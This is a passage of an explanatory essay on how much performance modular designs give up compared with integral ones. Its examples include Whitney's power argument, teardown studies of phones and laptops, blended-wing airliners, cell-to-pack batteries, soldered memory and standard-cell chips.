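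Interfaces also add material. A joint needs flanges, bolts or connectors that a one-piece design doesn't. Ulrich calls this "overhead" and expects more of it in bus and sectional architectures, where every part has the same kind of interface. If one part needs a heavy connector, every part gets one, even the lightest. Standard parts can be wasteful in a similar way, such as when a manufacturer uses a power supply with slightly more capacity than the product needs.

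The performance penalty of modularity matters more for some products than others. Ulrich contrasts the modular diesel engine of a truck with the integral engine of a racing motorcycle. The truck's engine is small compared with its payload, but on the motorcycle even small increases in mass and volume matter. In an invented example, suppose that making an engine modular adds 10% to its mass. A one-tonne truck engine gains 100 kg, or 0.25% of a loaded 40-tonne truck. A 60 kg racing engine gains only 6 kg, but that is 2.6% of the 230 kg combined mass of motorcycle and rider, about ten times the truck's percentage increase.

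Even the high-performance motorcycle can have a fairly modular ignition system, with a separate spark plug, wiring and coil. Its designers gave up modularity only where it would have reduced performance the most.

Saving material also saves money when a factory makes millions of a product, so manufacturers sometimes choose integral architectures for cheap disposable products like pens and razors. A few products, such as boat anchors, benefit from extra mass.

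### Whitney's argument from power

Ulrich's account doesn't explain why chip designers can build from standard blocks and still get excellent products. Daniel Whitney, a mechanical engineer at MIT, faced this question in the late 1980s, when he and his colleagues were studying complex devices such as missile seeker heads and instant cameras. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded the work and urged them to "get smart" and design such things the way engineers design chips. In *Physical Limits to Modularity*, Whitney (2002) explains why he thought this advice was wrong.

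Chip design has two separate stages. Specialists first design and test a small library of standard elements, such as logic gates. Other engineers then combine millions of these elements without redesigning them. By Whitney's figures from the 1990s, about 300 people could bring a microprocessor with three million parts to production in three years, or about 900 person-years. A car with about 10,000 parts took 750 to 1,500 people about four years, or 3,000 to 6,000 person-years. The comparison exaggerates how much easier chips are to design, because the chip's three million parts are copies of a few types, while most of the car's parts are designed for that car.

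Whitney thinks the underlying difference between a chip and a product like a jet engine or a car is power. The engine and the car exist to deliver power, while a chip processes signals, and the electricity in it matters only for the information it represents. He develops this into five points.

Whitney's first point is that high power brings powerful side effects. Chips suffer from stray heat and from interference between neighbouring wires, but these usually carry little power, and designers can deal with them by spacing the wires further apart or adding error-correcting codes. In a machine, vibration, friction or cracking can involve about as much power as the main function. Whitney writes that a jet engine's rotor has to be balanced to within about 0.01% or it will explode. A five-volt digital circuit has far more tolerance, since it treats anything from 0 to 0.5 volts as 0 and anything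 from 4.5 to 5 volts as 5.

Connected machines also load each other. A propeller resists the turbine that turns it, so the turbine runs differently with the propeller attached. Whitney calls this back-loading. Logic gates barely load each other, because each gate draws almost no power from the one before it.

Whitney (2011), in *Constraints*, a set of lecture slides, explains back-loading with a simple circuit. A source with internal resistance Rₛ supplies a load with resistance Rₗ. Standard circuit theory then gives:

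Share of the source's voltage that reaches the load = Rₗ ÷ (Rₛ + Rₗ)

Power delivered, as a share of the most the source could deliver = 4RₛRₗ ÷ (Rₛ + Rₗ)²

A load gets the most power from a source when their resistances are equal, which engineers call impedance matching. But a matched load is very sensitive to its neighbours, so connecting a second, identical load beside it reduces the power it receives.

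| Load resistance ÷ source resistance | Power delivered to one load, as a share of the maximum | Fall in that load's voltage when a second is added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 33% |
| 100 | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0004% | 0.0001% |

Whitney puts the ratio in chips at a million or more (bottom row). An engineer can connect another gate without disturbing the first, but only because hardly any power passes between them. For a turbine and a propeller to have the same ratio, he writes, the turbine would have to be the size of a house and the propeller the size of a small cooling fan. So mechanical engineers accept back-loading and design the two together.

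Third, dividing a product into modules limits function sharing, in which one part does several jobs. The outer case of a car's automatic transmission carries the driving load, holds the oil in, reduces noise, keeps the gears and shafts in position, and provides a base for the output shafts and suspension. In his slides, Whitney imagines a modular replacement with a metal frame for the loads and alignment, a plastic membrane for the oil, and foam for the noise. He argues that machines built with one element per function would inevitably be too big, too heavy or too wasteful of energy. Some sharing is also unavoidable, since a rotating shaft that transmits force also stores energy, whether or not its designer wants it to.

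Fourth, because of back-loading, mechanical parts behave differently in a system than they do alone. Engineers therefore test engines and transmissions on a dynamometer, a machine that applies a load, but they still have to recheck the parts in the complete product. Chip designers can usually skip the recheck if they have followed the design rules for their library.

Finally, Whitney argues that high-power interfaces are hard to standardise because they have no size to spare. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer's motherboard bear more force when someone plugs them in than in normal use. They are much bigger than the signals require, so manufacturers can agree on a standard shape without impairing the main function. But a joint that carries high power already takes up valuable space and adds weight, and it has to suit its application.

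Powerful side effects, and parts that change their behaviour once connected, mainly make a modular machine harder to design and test. Function sharing and the size of interfaces affect performance directly, because they change how much material the product needs. Back-loading complicates design and also affects performance. Engineers can make a turbine nearly unaffected by its load, but only by making it enormously oversized.

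### A worked example

An example with invented dimensions shows where the extra mass comes from. A metal box protects electronics on the outside of a vehicle. Its walls have a total area of one square metre and must carry a load, keep water out and conduct heat away. Aluminium weighs 2.7 kg per square metre for each millimetre of thickness.

Suppose a wall must be 3 mm thick to carry the load, 1 mm to seal and 2 mm to spread the heat. A modular design with a separate layer for each function needs 6 mm in total, while an integral design can use a single 3 mm wall for all three.

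| Part | Modular design (kg) | Integral design (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Load-bearing wall, 3 mm | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| Watertight liner, 1 mm | 2.7 | 0 |
| Heat-spreading plate, 2 mm | 5.4 | 0 |
| Bolts, flanges and filler between layers | 1.2 | 0 |
| Total | 17.4 | 8.1 |

The modular box weighs more than twice as much as the integral one. Of the extra 9.3 kg, the duplicated walls account for 8.1 kg and the joints for only 1.2 kg, so better connectors would save little weight. The modular box would probably also run hotter, since heat has to cross the joints between its layers.

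This comparison is slightly unfair to the modular design, because separate parts can be made of different materials. An open frame weighing 5 kg might carry the load, and a plastic liner weighing 1 kg might keep the water out. With the same heat-spreading plate and joints, the total falls to 12.6 kg, which is still 56% heavier than the integral box.

The weight penalty shrinks when one function needs far more material than the others. If the load required a wall 20 mm thick, the integral box would weigh 54 kg and the original modular design 63.3 kg, only 17% more.

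Extra mass on a vehicle also requires more mass to carry it. Suppose each added kilogram requires 0.3 kg of reinforcement to the springs, brakes and structure, and that this reinforcement needs reinforcing in the same proportion. One added kilogram then becomes 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 1.43 kg, and the 9.3 kg penalty becomes 13.3 kg.

One wall can do all three jobs here because more metal doesn't impair any of them. If the box had to keep heat out, a solid aluminium wall would be a bad choice, and a separate layer of insulation might perform better. Using one part for several functions can also force a compromise between them. Whitney's example is the seal around a car door. A tighter seal keeps water out better but makes the door harder to close.

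### Where power is a poor guide

Whitney's abstract says that the absolute level of power seems to separate products whose designers can choose modules freely from products whose designers can't. His examples don't fit this very well. He describes high-power systems as running from kilowatts to gigawatts, but his table of them includes an instant camera at perhaps 30 watts and a missile seeker head at perhaps 50. He lists a mechanical calculator at perhaps 10 watts among the signal processors. The camera and the seeker head have to fit a lot into a small space, which may explain their design better than their power does.

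Ulrich's examples are harder to reconcile with the idea. A heavy truck's engine is usually at least as powerful as a racing motorcycle's, but the truck is the more modular vehicle. He also lists the freight train as a sectional architecture, in which wagons join through identical couplings. A locomotive can transmit thousands of kilowatts through those couplings, and their weight hardly matters.

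Household electricity is another exception. A kettle draws two or three kilowatts through a standard plug, and switching on a second kettle barely affects the first because the supply is far larger than any one load, much like the middle row of the table above. This spare capacity is practical because millions of customers share the grid and nobody has to carry it. An aircraft designer can't oversize an engine in the same way because the aircraft has to carry the extra weight.

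Hölttä and colleagues proposed a modularity index, the SMI, on which their desk phone scored 0.87 and their mobile phone 0.78, while the desktop computer scored 0.87 and the laptop 0.84. If higher absolute power made products less modular, the laptop should have scored higher than the desktop, because laptops generally use less power. Hölttä and colleagues suggested instead that the portable products scored lower because they had tighter limits on weight, volume and energy use. Two pairs of products are weak evidence, and the gap between the computers is small, but the difference is in the same direction in both pairs.

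Chips show that a low-power product can have the same problems. Whitney conceded in a 2002 footnote that densely packed chips need more system-level checking, and that too many hot components close together can cause trouble. His 2005 revision of *Physical Limits to Modularity* presents chip heat as a test of his theory. It also adds a sixth point, that side effects in high-power systems spread between modules along paths nobody defined as interfaces. Processor heat had begun to spread this way in laptops, and Intel was advising computer makers on cooling as well as selling them processors.

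Whitney took this as confirmation, since chips had become less modular as their power rose. It supports a link between power and integrality, but not the idea that the absolute level of power is the deciding factor. A laptop's processor uses far less power than a kettle, but its heat is a problem because it comes from a tiny area inside a thin, battery-powered computer.

Being mechanical doesn't stop a product from being modular either. *Synthesis of mass-spring networks from high-level code descriptions* (2025) describes a program that compiles code into mechanical devices made from standard blocks of masses and springs. Its examples are a robot that finds its way through a maze and a lock that opens with a numerical passcode. These devices exist only in simulation, but they suggest that machines that mainly process signals can be built from standard blocks, much as chips are.

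Engineers can sometimes build power-transmitting machines from standard parts too. Ward and Seering's *The Performance of a Mechanical Design 'Compiler'* reports successful tests of a program that takes a schematic and a specification for a mechanical design and returns the catalogue numbers of the best parts. But the program selects only from the catalogue, and a design with purpose-made parts might still be lighter or more efficient.

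Power relative to the mass and space available is therefore a better guide than power alone. Whitney comes close to saying this when he writes that modular design sometimes works for mechanical products but fails under severe limits on weight, space or energy.

### One part, several independent functions

Nam Suh's independence axiom tells designers to keep functions uncoupled, but it allows them to put several functions in one part, so it doesn't conflict with the argument above. In *Introduction to Axiomatic Design*, Suh (1996) says that people often confuse functional independence with physical independence.

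His example is an aluminium drinks can. According to an expert at a can manufacturer, it has 12 functional requirements, such as holding pressure, surviving a drop, stacking and opening easily. But it has only three pieces: the body, the lid and the tab. The designer meets the 12 requirements by setting 12 features, most of them details of shape, like the thickness of the body and the curve of the base.

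Suh also accepts designs in which some settings affect more than one function, provided there is an order in which the designer can set them. The box from the worked example could have cooling fins cast into its wall:

Strength = a × wall thickness

Cooling = b × wall thickness + c × fin height

The designer sets the thickness to get the right strength, then adjusts the fin height, which does not affect strength, to get the right cooling. Suh calls this a decoupled design. Like a single-lever mixer tap, the box satisfies his independence axiom but is not modular in Ulrich's sense.

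Gopalakrishnan, Kain and colleagues (2018) take a similar view in *Graph Partitioning Technique to Identify Physically Integrated Design Concepts*. They describe a one-piece opener for bottles and cans that serves two independent functions, and a centrifuge rotor that the German company EOS reduced from 32 parts to three by redesigning it for 3D printing. Printing makes such parts easier to produce, but the review *Function Integration in Additive Manufacturing* traces the effort to use as few components as possible back to conventional manufacturing.

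Conversely, Hong and Park (2011) point out that engineers who define modules by the physical relationships between components can violate the independence axiom. The product may then separate easily into parts even though its functions still depend on one another.

Suh's reply shows that designers can get much of the benefit of function sharing without coupling the functions, but not that they can get all of it. If the cooling fins also stiffened the box, the designer could make the wall thinner and save weight. But then fin height and wall thickness would each affect both strength and cooling. Suh calls such a design coupled and considers it unacceptable, though it might be the lightest.

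Mass is also hard to fit to the axiom. Suh's list for the can includes using as little aluminium as possible, but nearly every dimension of the can affects how much aluminium it needs. A designer could change the mass without affecting anything else only by adding or removing dead weight. Suh's method lets designers treat such a requirement as a constraint, a limit on the whole design. That keeps the table of functions tidy but doesn't show how to find the lightest design. Hölttä and colleagues similarly complain that methods for dividing products into modules have trouble accounting for weight and performance because these are constraints.

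The opener is also an easy example, because people use its two ends at different times. A transmission case has to do all its jobs at once with the same metal. Even functions that can be set independently can fail together, since a crack in the case could both let out the oil and misalign the gears.

### Conditions that predict a high cost

Dividing a physical product into modules is likely to cost the most performance under these conditions:

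- The performance that matters is global, such as mass, volume, drag or energy use.
- The product is close to a strict limit on one of these, and the parts in question make up a large share of the total.
- Several functions need material in the same place, and one piece could serve them all without much compromise.
- The parts exchange a lot of power for the mass and space that the joint between them can take up.
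- The source of power can't be much larger than its load, so each changes how the other runs.
- Heat, vibration or other side effects are strong enough to cross the boundaries between modules.
- Many different parts must use the same interface, so its size depends on the most demanding of them.

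## How much performance do modular physical products give up?

To measure how much performance modularity gives up, an engineer would need two products that do the same job with the same technology, one modular and one integral, each as good as its designers could make it. Companies rarely build such a pair because it would mean paying for a version they didn't intend to sell, so the evidence comes from weaker comparisons. Researchers have taken ordinary products apart and compared their architectures, and engineers in a few industries have removed a boundary between modules and reported or projected the gains.

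### Taking phones and computers apart

Hölttä and colleagues tested whether strict limits on mass, volume and power lead designers to couple a product's parts more tightly. They chose pairs of products that did nearly the same job, one portable and one that stayed on a desk. The phones were a 1996 Sony desk phone and a 1998 OKI cell phone, both old enough to have no extra functions. The computers were a 1999 Dell desktop and a 2000 Dell laptop.

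They took all four apart, built a design structure matrix for each, and calculated the singular value modularity index (SMI), the number of functions per part and the Guo–Gershenson index. The last column below shows one of the two components of the Guo–Gershenson index, the share of possible links between modules that actually exist.

| Product | SMI | Functions per part | Guo–Gershenson index | Links between modules |
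|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.869 | 4.07 | 0.59 | 0.13 |
| Cell phone | 0.782 | 4.64 | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| Desktop computer | 0.870 | 4.43 | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Laptop computer | 0.835 | 6.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 |

The portable product in both pairs is more integral on every measure. The phones hardly differ on the full Guo–Gershenson index, but the cell phone has almost twice the density of links between modules.

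In the cell phone, the upper half of the case connects to nearly every other part, and in the laptop the motherboard does. Neither product comes close to having every part connected to every other, and Hölttä and colleagues describe both as closer to a bus architecture than to a fully integral one.

Hölttä-Otto and de Weck extended the work in 2007 and again found that products with tight limits on weight or size tend to be rather integral. A related conference paper, *Metrics for Assessing Coupling Density and Modularity in Complex Products and Systems*, compares real products with randomly filled tables of the same size and density of links. The random tables have SMI scores between 0.25 and 0.45, a much narrower range than the real products' 0.05 to 0.95.

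The paper concludes that neither strong modularity nor strong integrality happens by accident, and that both result from deliberate design. The numbers support the first claim better than the second. Most parts of a physical object touch only a few neighbours, so its table will differ from a random one whatever its designers intended. All the phones and computers, including the two that count as integral, score far above the random range.

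None of these figures measures a loss of performance. The laptop's SMI is 0.035 lower than the desktop's, but nobody can convert that into grams or hours of battery life. The designers of the portable products faced strict limits and chose more integral architectures, which suggests they expected modular ones to do worse. To find out how much worse, someone would have to design a modular laptop with the same speed and battery life, then weigh it.

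The designers may also have had other reasons, since combining parts can save money in mass production and a laptop's maker doesn't have to leave room for expansion cards. Part of the difference between the computers could come from the measurement. The desktop's table has 76 filled cells and the laptop's has 44, so the desktop probably had a longer parts list, and for a bus-like product a longer list raises the SMI by itself.

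### Empty space inside the case

In *Are Modular Products Larger Than Integral Products?*, Celona, Embry-Pelrine and Hölttä-Otto (2007) wrote that nobody had yet studied quantitatively whether modular products are larger or heavier than integral ones. They measured the "packaging factor" of eight products, which is the share of a product's total volume that its contents fill.

For small products, they pressed modelling clay into every visible gap, closed the cover to squeeze out the excess, then removed the clay and measured its volume by water displacement. For most of the larger products, they relied mainly on a tape measure. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows what share of its actual volume the stationary product would take up if its contents were packed as tightly as those of the portable one.

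| Pair | Portable: share filled | Stationary: share filled | Stationary product if packed as tightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell phone and desk phone | 0.90 | 0.61 | 68% |
| Laptop and desktop | 0.90 | 0.18 | 20% |
| Walkman and cassette player | 0.63 | 0.33 | 52% |
| Portable and standalone CD player | 0.76 | 0.19 | 25% |

So the desktop could in principle shrink by 80% without losing any of its contents. Celona and colleagues conclude that the modular products did not need their extra size to function, and that size is no reason to avoid modularity. Their best example is the standalone CD player, which is wide mainly to stack neatly with other stereo equipment.

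That explanation works well for the CD player and less well for the desktop. The empty space in a desktop computer lets air flow over hot parts, gives people room to work inside, and leaves places for cards and drives the owner may add later. Those places for additions are part of what makes the desktop modular, so modularity does account for at least some of the unused volume. Nobody repacked the desktop to find out how much of that volume could be removed.

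The packaging factor doesn't capture one of the main drawbacks that Ulrich and Whitney predicted. It counts connectors, flanges and the casings around modules as used space, because clay can't fill them. A product with many duplicated walls could therefore score well. The evidence also overlaps with the earlier study, since the phones and computers are the same four products. On one measure, functions per part, the Walkman even came out more modular than the larger cassette player.

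Tight packing can also limit performance. Weinstein (2004), in *Power Management as a System-Level Inhibitor of Modularity*, an MIT thesis supervised by Whitney, reports that as processors became more powerful, laptop makers couldn't cool the chips at a reasonable price in so small a case, and batteries couldn't run them for a useful length of time. A desktop has more room for cooling and draws its power from the wall. Because the laptop is smaller but the desktop can be faster, comparing them can't give a single figure for how much performance modularity gives up.

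### Blended-wing aircraft

Aircraft designers have come closer to comparing two architectures for the same job. Hölttä and colleagues reproduce Boeing's projections for a blended-wing aircraft, whose wing and body merge into one wide, flat shape. Boeing compared it with a version of the A3XX, the conventional Airbus design that became the A380. Both would carry about 480 passengers roughly 8,700 nautical miles. Boeing projected that its design would weigh 19% less when empty, have an 18% lower maximum take-off weight, need 19% less engine thrust and burn 32% less fuel per seat.

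In steady flight, and with equally efficient engines, the fuel an aircraft burns per mile is roughly proportional to its weight divided by its lift-to-drag ratio. An 18% cut in weight alone would bring fuel burn down to 82% of the A3XX's. To reach the projected 68%, the blended wing would also need a lift-to-drag ratio about 21% higher (0.82 ÷ 0.68 = 1.21). The projected saving therefore depends about equally on a lighter structure and a better aerodynamic shape, and a shortfall in either would reduce it.

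Boeing was also comparing its own unbuilt design with a competitor's. Ahuja, Perron and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of blended wing body and tube-and-wing performance characteristics*, tried to isolate the effect of the airframe. They sized both types of aircraft for 225 passengers and 5,000 nautical miles, and at first gave both the same engine. When they re-sized the engines to suit each shape, the modelled blended wing burned 25% less fuel than a conventional tube-and-wing aircraft and 21% less than an advanced one.

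The choice of baseline matters even more when the comparison is with an aircraft already in service. In the NASA paper *Technologies and Concepts for Reducing the Fuel Burn of Subsonic Transport Aircraft*, Nickol reports that new technology could cut the fuel burn of a large tube-and-wing airliner by 42% compared with the Boeing 777-200. If a blended-wing aircraft used half as much fuel as the 777-200, it would use only 14% less than the advanced tube-and-wing design, which would use 58% as much (50 ÷ 58 = 0.86). The new shape would account for that 14%, and the rest of the saving would come from engines, materials and other improvements that either shape could use.

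The startup JetZero says its blended-wing aircraft could cut fuel use by as much as half, according to a Reuters article republished as Ya Libnan's *In Mojave Desert, startup JetZero builds novel plane* (2026). The article doesn't give a baseline. JetZero is aiming at the market for 200 to 270 seats that the Boeing 757 and 767 once served, and an advanced tube-and-wing aircraft would also use much less fuel than those planes. Bjorn Fehrm, an analyst at Leeham News, told Reuters that the savings from the blended-wing shape were unproven and that the shape suited military aircraft better than airliners.

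JetZero's full-size demonstrator was still under construction at the end of 2026. By June, the company had changed key parts of the design and expected a first assessment of the demonstrator's readiness to fly at the end of the year (Aviation Week, *JetZero Reveals Revised BWB Design As Demonstrator Takes Shape*). It then secured a $100 million loan, with the first flight planned for the last quarter of 2027 (AirPro News, *JetZero Closes $100M Loan to Fund Jet1 Demonstrator Build*, 2026). In October, the US Federal Aviation Administration awarded $5.3 million for instruments to measure the airflow in flight (Comoglio, *JetZero Wins $5.3M FAA CLEEN IV Award for Jet1 Demonstrator*, 2026).

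Those measurements should help settle the question of drag, but probably not the question of weight. A round tube holds pressure very efficiently because the pressure stretches its skin evenly. A wide, flat cabin tends to bend outwards, so it needs extra structure. In the demonstrator, only the cockpit will be pressurised, and fuel tanks will sit where the passengers would be, so it won't show how much weight an airliner would gain by giving up the separate tube.

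Merging the wing and fuselage has also made aircraft harder to control. *Reachability-Based Design Optimization for Aircraft Maneuverability* (2026) puts the promised saving in fuel and operating costs at around 20–30%, but describes serious control problems in Boeing's early sub-scale tests. Some design choices that improved performance worsened control. Such trade-offs are complex and sometimes unintuitive because the wing and fuselage are not distinct.

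Conventional airliners aren't strictly modular either. Their wings usually hold the fuel and often carry the engines, and changing the length of the fuselage can change how big a tail the aircraft needs, so the comparison is between a fairly integral design and a very integral one. An airliner with a separate part for every function would presumably burn more fuel than either.

### Battery packs without modules

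Unlike the blended wing, battery packs with fewer internal boundaries are already in use in electric cars. Makers have usually grouped the cells into modules, each with its own housing and connectors, and then installed the modules in the pack. In a "cell-to-pack" design, they leave out the modules and install the cells directly in the pack.

The loss of space compounds at each level. Suppose cells fill 80% of each module and modules fill 70% of the pack. The cells then fill only 56% of the pack (0.80 × 0.70). If the maker instead puts the cells directly in the pack and they fill 70% of it, a pack of the same size holds 25% more cells.

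The Chinese battery maker CATL introduced its first pack of this kind in 2019. It said the design used 15–20% more of the pack's volume, stored 10–15% more energy per kilogram and needed 40% fewer parts. By these figures, a pack with modules uses about 13–17% less of its volume and stores about 9–13% less energy per kilogram than the new design.

BYD, another Chinese manufacturer, claimed a much larger gain in 2020. It said its Blade battery used space over 50% more efficiently than earlier packs of the same chemistry. BYD had also changed the shape of the cells, which are long and thin and lie side by side across the pack. They help to stiffen it, so they do some of the work of the surrounding structure. The gain therefore comes from new cells and function sharing as well as from removing modules, and it may also reflect a less efficient baseline.

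Cell chemistry makes an even bigger difference. CATL said in 2022 that its third-generation cell-to-pack design, which has no modules, had an energy density of up to 255 watt-hours per kilogram with nickel-based cells, but 160 with iron phosphate cells. The nickel-based figure is 59% higher, a difference several times the gain CATL reported from removing modules. A comparison of an old modular pack with a new integral one could easily credit the architecture with an improvement that came from the cells.

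This is still better evidence than the aircraft projections, because companies sell these packs in large numbers and engineers can weigh them and take them apart. However, the percentages come from manufacturers, who chose their own baselines.

When a maker glues battery cells straight into the pack, the owner loses the chance of a cheap repair. Suppose one module fails in a $10,000 pack of ten. Ignoring labour, replacing it costs $1,000. If the pack has no modules, a workshop may have to replace all of it. If 2% of cars have such a fault, the average cost per car rises from $20 to $200. A maker could accept that quite easily in exchange for more range and fewer parts, but an owner whose warranty has run out faces a bill ten times as high.

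The pack itself can remain a module of the car. A workshop may be able to unbolt and replace it even if nobody can replace the cells inside. But some makers have also integrated the pack into the car's body. In Tesla's structural pack, foam holds the cells in place and the pack forms part of the car's floor.

### Soldered memory in a desktop computer

In February 2025, Framework, an American company known for laptops that owners can repair and upgrade, announced a small desktop computer with memory soldered to the main circuit board, so the owner can never add more. Framework said it had spent months with AMD, which makes the processor, looking for a way to use removable memory, and had concluded that this wasn't technically feasible at the speed it wanted.

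Speed here means bandwidth, the amount of data that can pass between memory and processor each second. It depends on the number of wires carrying data and the number of times per second each one can transfer a bit:

Bandwidth = number of data wires × transfers per second ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes. Framework's desktop has 256 data wires and makes 8 billion transfers per second, which gives 256 gigabytes per second. An ordinary pair of removable laptop modules has 128 wires and makes 5.6 billion transfers per second, which gives 89.6 gigabytes per second.

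At 8 billion transfers per second, each bit lasts 125 trillionths of a second. The signal travels about two centimetres along a circuit board in that time. Connectors and extra lengths of wire cause small reflections that can blur one bit into the next. Soldering the chips close to the processor avoids the connector and keeps the wires short.

The desktop has nearly three times the bandwidth of the laptop modules, but only part of that difference comes from soldering. The desktop's memory has twice as many wires, and each wire makes 1.43 times as many transfers per second. LPCAMM2, a newer removable module, already ran at 7.5 billion transfers per second over 128 wires, only 6% slower per wire than Framework's soldered memory. Framework said the difficulty was reaching such speeds over a 256-wire connection.

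Removable memory can also reach much higher bandwidth in a bigger machine. AMD's server processors from 2022 support 12 channels of removable memory, each with 64 data wires running at 4.8 billion transfers per second, for a total of about 461 gigabytes per second. Those servers need much larger circuit boards and use more power. Framework's trade-off is therefore specific to a small computer built around one particular processor.

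The extra bandwidth helps language models much more than programs that keep most of their data inside the processor, and Framework promoted the computer partly for running such models at home. A typical model has to read all the parameters it uses from memory to produce each token, or piece of a word. If those parameters take up 40 gigabytes, bandwidth limits the soldered machine to 6.4 tokens per second and a machine with ordinary laptop memory modules to 2.2.

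Framework kept most of the computer modular. The main board has a standard size, so it fits other cases, and the owner can replace the storage. Framework made the memory and processor one inseparable unit because separating them would have reduced performance more than separating any other parts. If a memory chip fails, though, the owner may have to replace the whole board, which is expensive.

### Whitney's forecast

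Whitney ended his 2002 argument about power by predicting that complex mechanical products "will not become more modular in the future". He didn't expect their designers to adopt the chip industry's two-stage method. He expected technical and business pressures to conflict, and noted that injection moulding, die casting and rapid prototyping were already helping engineers make more integrated parts.

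Battery packs fit the forecast well. They carry a lot of power, weight and space matter in a car, and leading manufacturers have removed a layer of modules. But the business pressures haven't worked as Whitney expected. Leaving out the modules gives the maker a better pack with fewer parts to buy and assemble, so the maker has both technical and commercial reasons to remove them, while the owner has an interest in keeping them.

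The blended wing is weaker support for the forecast because airlines still fly tube-and-wing aircraft. It shows only that some engineers see more integration as the way to a better airliner. Either outcome for JetZero would be consistent with the forecast, since success would make a major type of mechanical product less modular and failure would leave airliners about as modular as they are now.

The forecast doesn't cover Framework's computer, because Whitney classed computers as signal processors. The computer fits his reasoning about interfaces better than his emphasis on power. At 8 billion transfers per second, connectors have largely lost the spare capacity that made them easy to standardise. Weinstein argued in 2004 that power and heat were pushing laptops towards integral designs. Many thin laptops now have soldered memory, but makers can still resist the trend. Framework's own laptops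 have replaceable main boards and mostly removable memory.

Cordless power tools are a counterexample. Many manufacturers now sell one type of battery that fits dozens of their drills, saws and other tools. These tools transmit hundreds of watts and people have to hold them up, yet their batteries have become more modular since Whitney wrote. The shared battery is probably heavier than the smallest tools need. Buyers seem to accept the extra weight because they can own fewer batteries.

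So the forecast has held up in some prominent cases but not as a general rule. It is also hard to test, because Whitney didn't specify a measure of modularity or a date, and nobody has tracked a broad sample of mechanical products with the same measure since 2002. The cases here are also a biased sample, because engineers advertise the gain when they remove a boundary between parts but have less to announce when they keep one and lose little performance.

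### Sizes of the penalty

Each penalty in the table is what the more modular design loses relative to the more integral one, so some figures look larger than the advertised savings. For example, if a blended-wing aircraft burns 25% less fuel than a conventional one, the conventional one burns 33% more.

| Case | Apparent penalty for the more modular design | What else differed | Quality of evidence |
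|---|---|---|---|
| Phones and computers taken apart | None measured | Portability, parts lists | Good evidence that tight limits go with integration, but no evidence on cost |
| Desktop and laptop volume | Up to 80% of the desktop's volume | Cooling, room for expansion, speed | Measured, but nobody built a repacked desktop |
| Airliner, Boeing's projection | 47% more fuel per seat | Competing companies' designs | Weak: a company's projection for an unbuilt aircraft |
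| Airliner, engines re-sized for each shape | 27–33% more fuel | Assumptions about structure and technology | Moderate: computer models, with no full-size aircraft flown |
| Battery pack, CATL's 2019 figures | 13–17% less usable volume, 9–13% less energy per kilogram | Possibly cell design and the choice of baseline | Moderate: packs on sale, but the maker's own figures |
| Small desktop's memory | 65% less bandwidth, or 30% less per wire | Twice as many wires in the soldered version | Good on bandwidth, weaker on whether a removable version was impossible |

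## How much performance do modular chips and software give up?

Computing allows cleaner comparisons than aircraft or batteries do, because engineers can build modular and integral versions of the same function and run them on similar hardware. Modularity also ought to sacrifice little performance in computing. Whitney argued that chip designers can combine standard blocks freely because signals carry so little power, but this doesn't tell us how much speed the method gives up. In the four cases below, the modular version ranges from nearly five times slower than a more integral one to slightly faster.

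### Standard cells and custom circuits

A standard cell is a ready-made logic gate or storage element. The cells in a library have matching heights and documented behaviour, so software can choose them, pack them into rows and wire them together. In a full custom design, engineers draw the transistors and wires themselves and can shape each gate to suit its neighbours. Most designers of application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for one application, use the automated standard-cell method.

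*Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* (Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer, 2001) estimated that even good automated designs might be two to five times slower than handcrafted ones. Using standard cells accounts for only part of that gap. Chinnery's 2013 slides, *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom*, break the gap down by cause. The figures below show how many times slower each cause can make an automated design, first for typical work and then for excellent work.

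| Cause | Typical design | Excellent design |
|---|---|---|
| Microarchitecture, including pipelining | 2.1 | 1.0 |
| Manufacturing process and its variation | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Clock signals and registers | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Cell design, and the sizes of cells and wires | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Placement of the parts | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Logic design | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Logic style | 1.2 | 1.2 |

Pipelining splits a calculation into stages so that the chip can start the next calculation before finishing the current one, and a designer can do this well or badly with any kind of cell. The manufacturing figure partly reflects how companies sell chips. The maker of an expensive processor can test each chip and sell the fastest at a premium, while most automated designs have to work even when the factory produces a slow batch.

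Only the rows for cell design and logic style depend much on the library. Custom designers can use faster circuits that automated tools can't handle safely. One example is a bare pass gate, a switch that connects its neighbours electrically, so its behaviour depends on them. This dependence is a small-scale case of Whitney's back-loading, and a standard library excludes bare pass gates to keep its cells independent.

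Multiplying those two rows gives a slowdown of 1.8 times for typical work and 1.3 times for excellent work. Both figures are probably too high. The cell row includes the widths of wires, which aren't part of any cell, and Chinnery warns that the factors can't simply be multiplied. Multiplying all his typical figures gives a slowdown of 24 times, which is three times the largest gap he reports.

Automated designs also use three to seven times as much power, according to Chinnery and Keutzer in *Overview of the Factors Affecting the Power Consumption*. They thought better tools and libraries could reduce the difference to about 2.6 times. In the 2013 slides, logic style still accounts for a factor of 1.5 in excellent designs, but microarchitecture accounts for a larger factor of 2.0.

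In one case, standard cells outperformed custom design. Toshiba used automated tools to redesign a processing unit of the Cell, the chip in the PlayStation 3. Its version ran 12.5% faster than a custom one made with the same generation of technology, and took up 30% less area. The original designers had divided the unit into blocks of several thousand transistors each. Toshiba's blocks were 10 to 100 times larger, and a square layout made the wires 30% shorter. So Toshiba's unit was more modular at the level of gates but had far fewer boundaries between blocks. It also used some custom design techniques, such as extra-wide wires on the slowest paths.

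Chinnery estimates that the automated method is about 16 times as productive as full custom design, and custom teams rarely have time to use every available technique. The best possible custom chip might still be faster than Toshiba's, but nobody finished one. Standard cells likely dominate modern chip design, according to course material from Worcester Polytechnic Institute. Factories have moved to much finer processes since 2013, so Chinnery's figures are more useful for ranking the causes of the gap than for estimating its size today.

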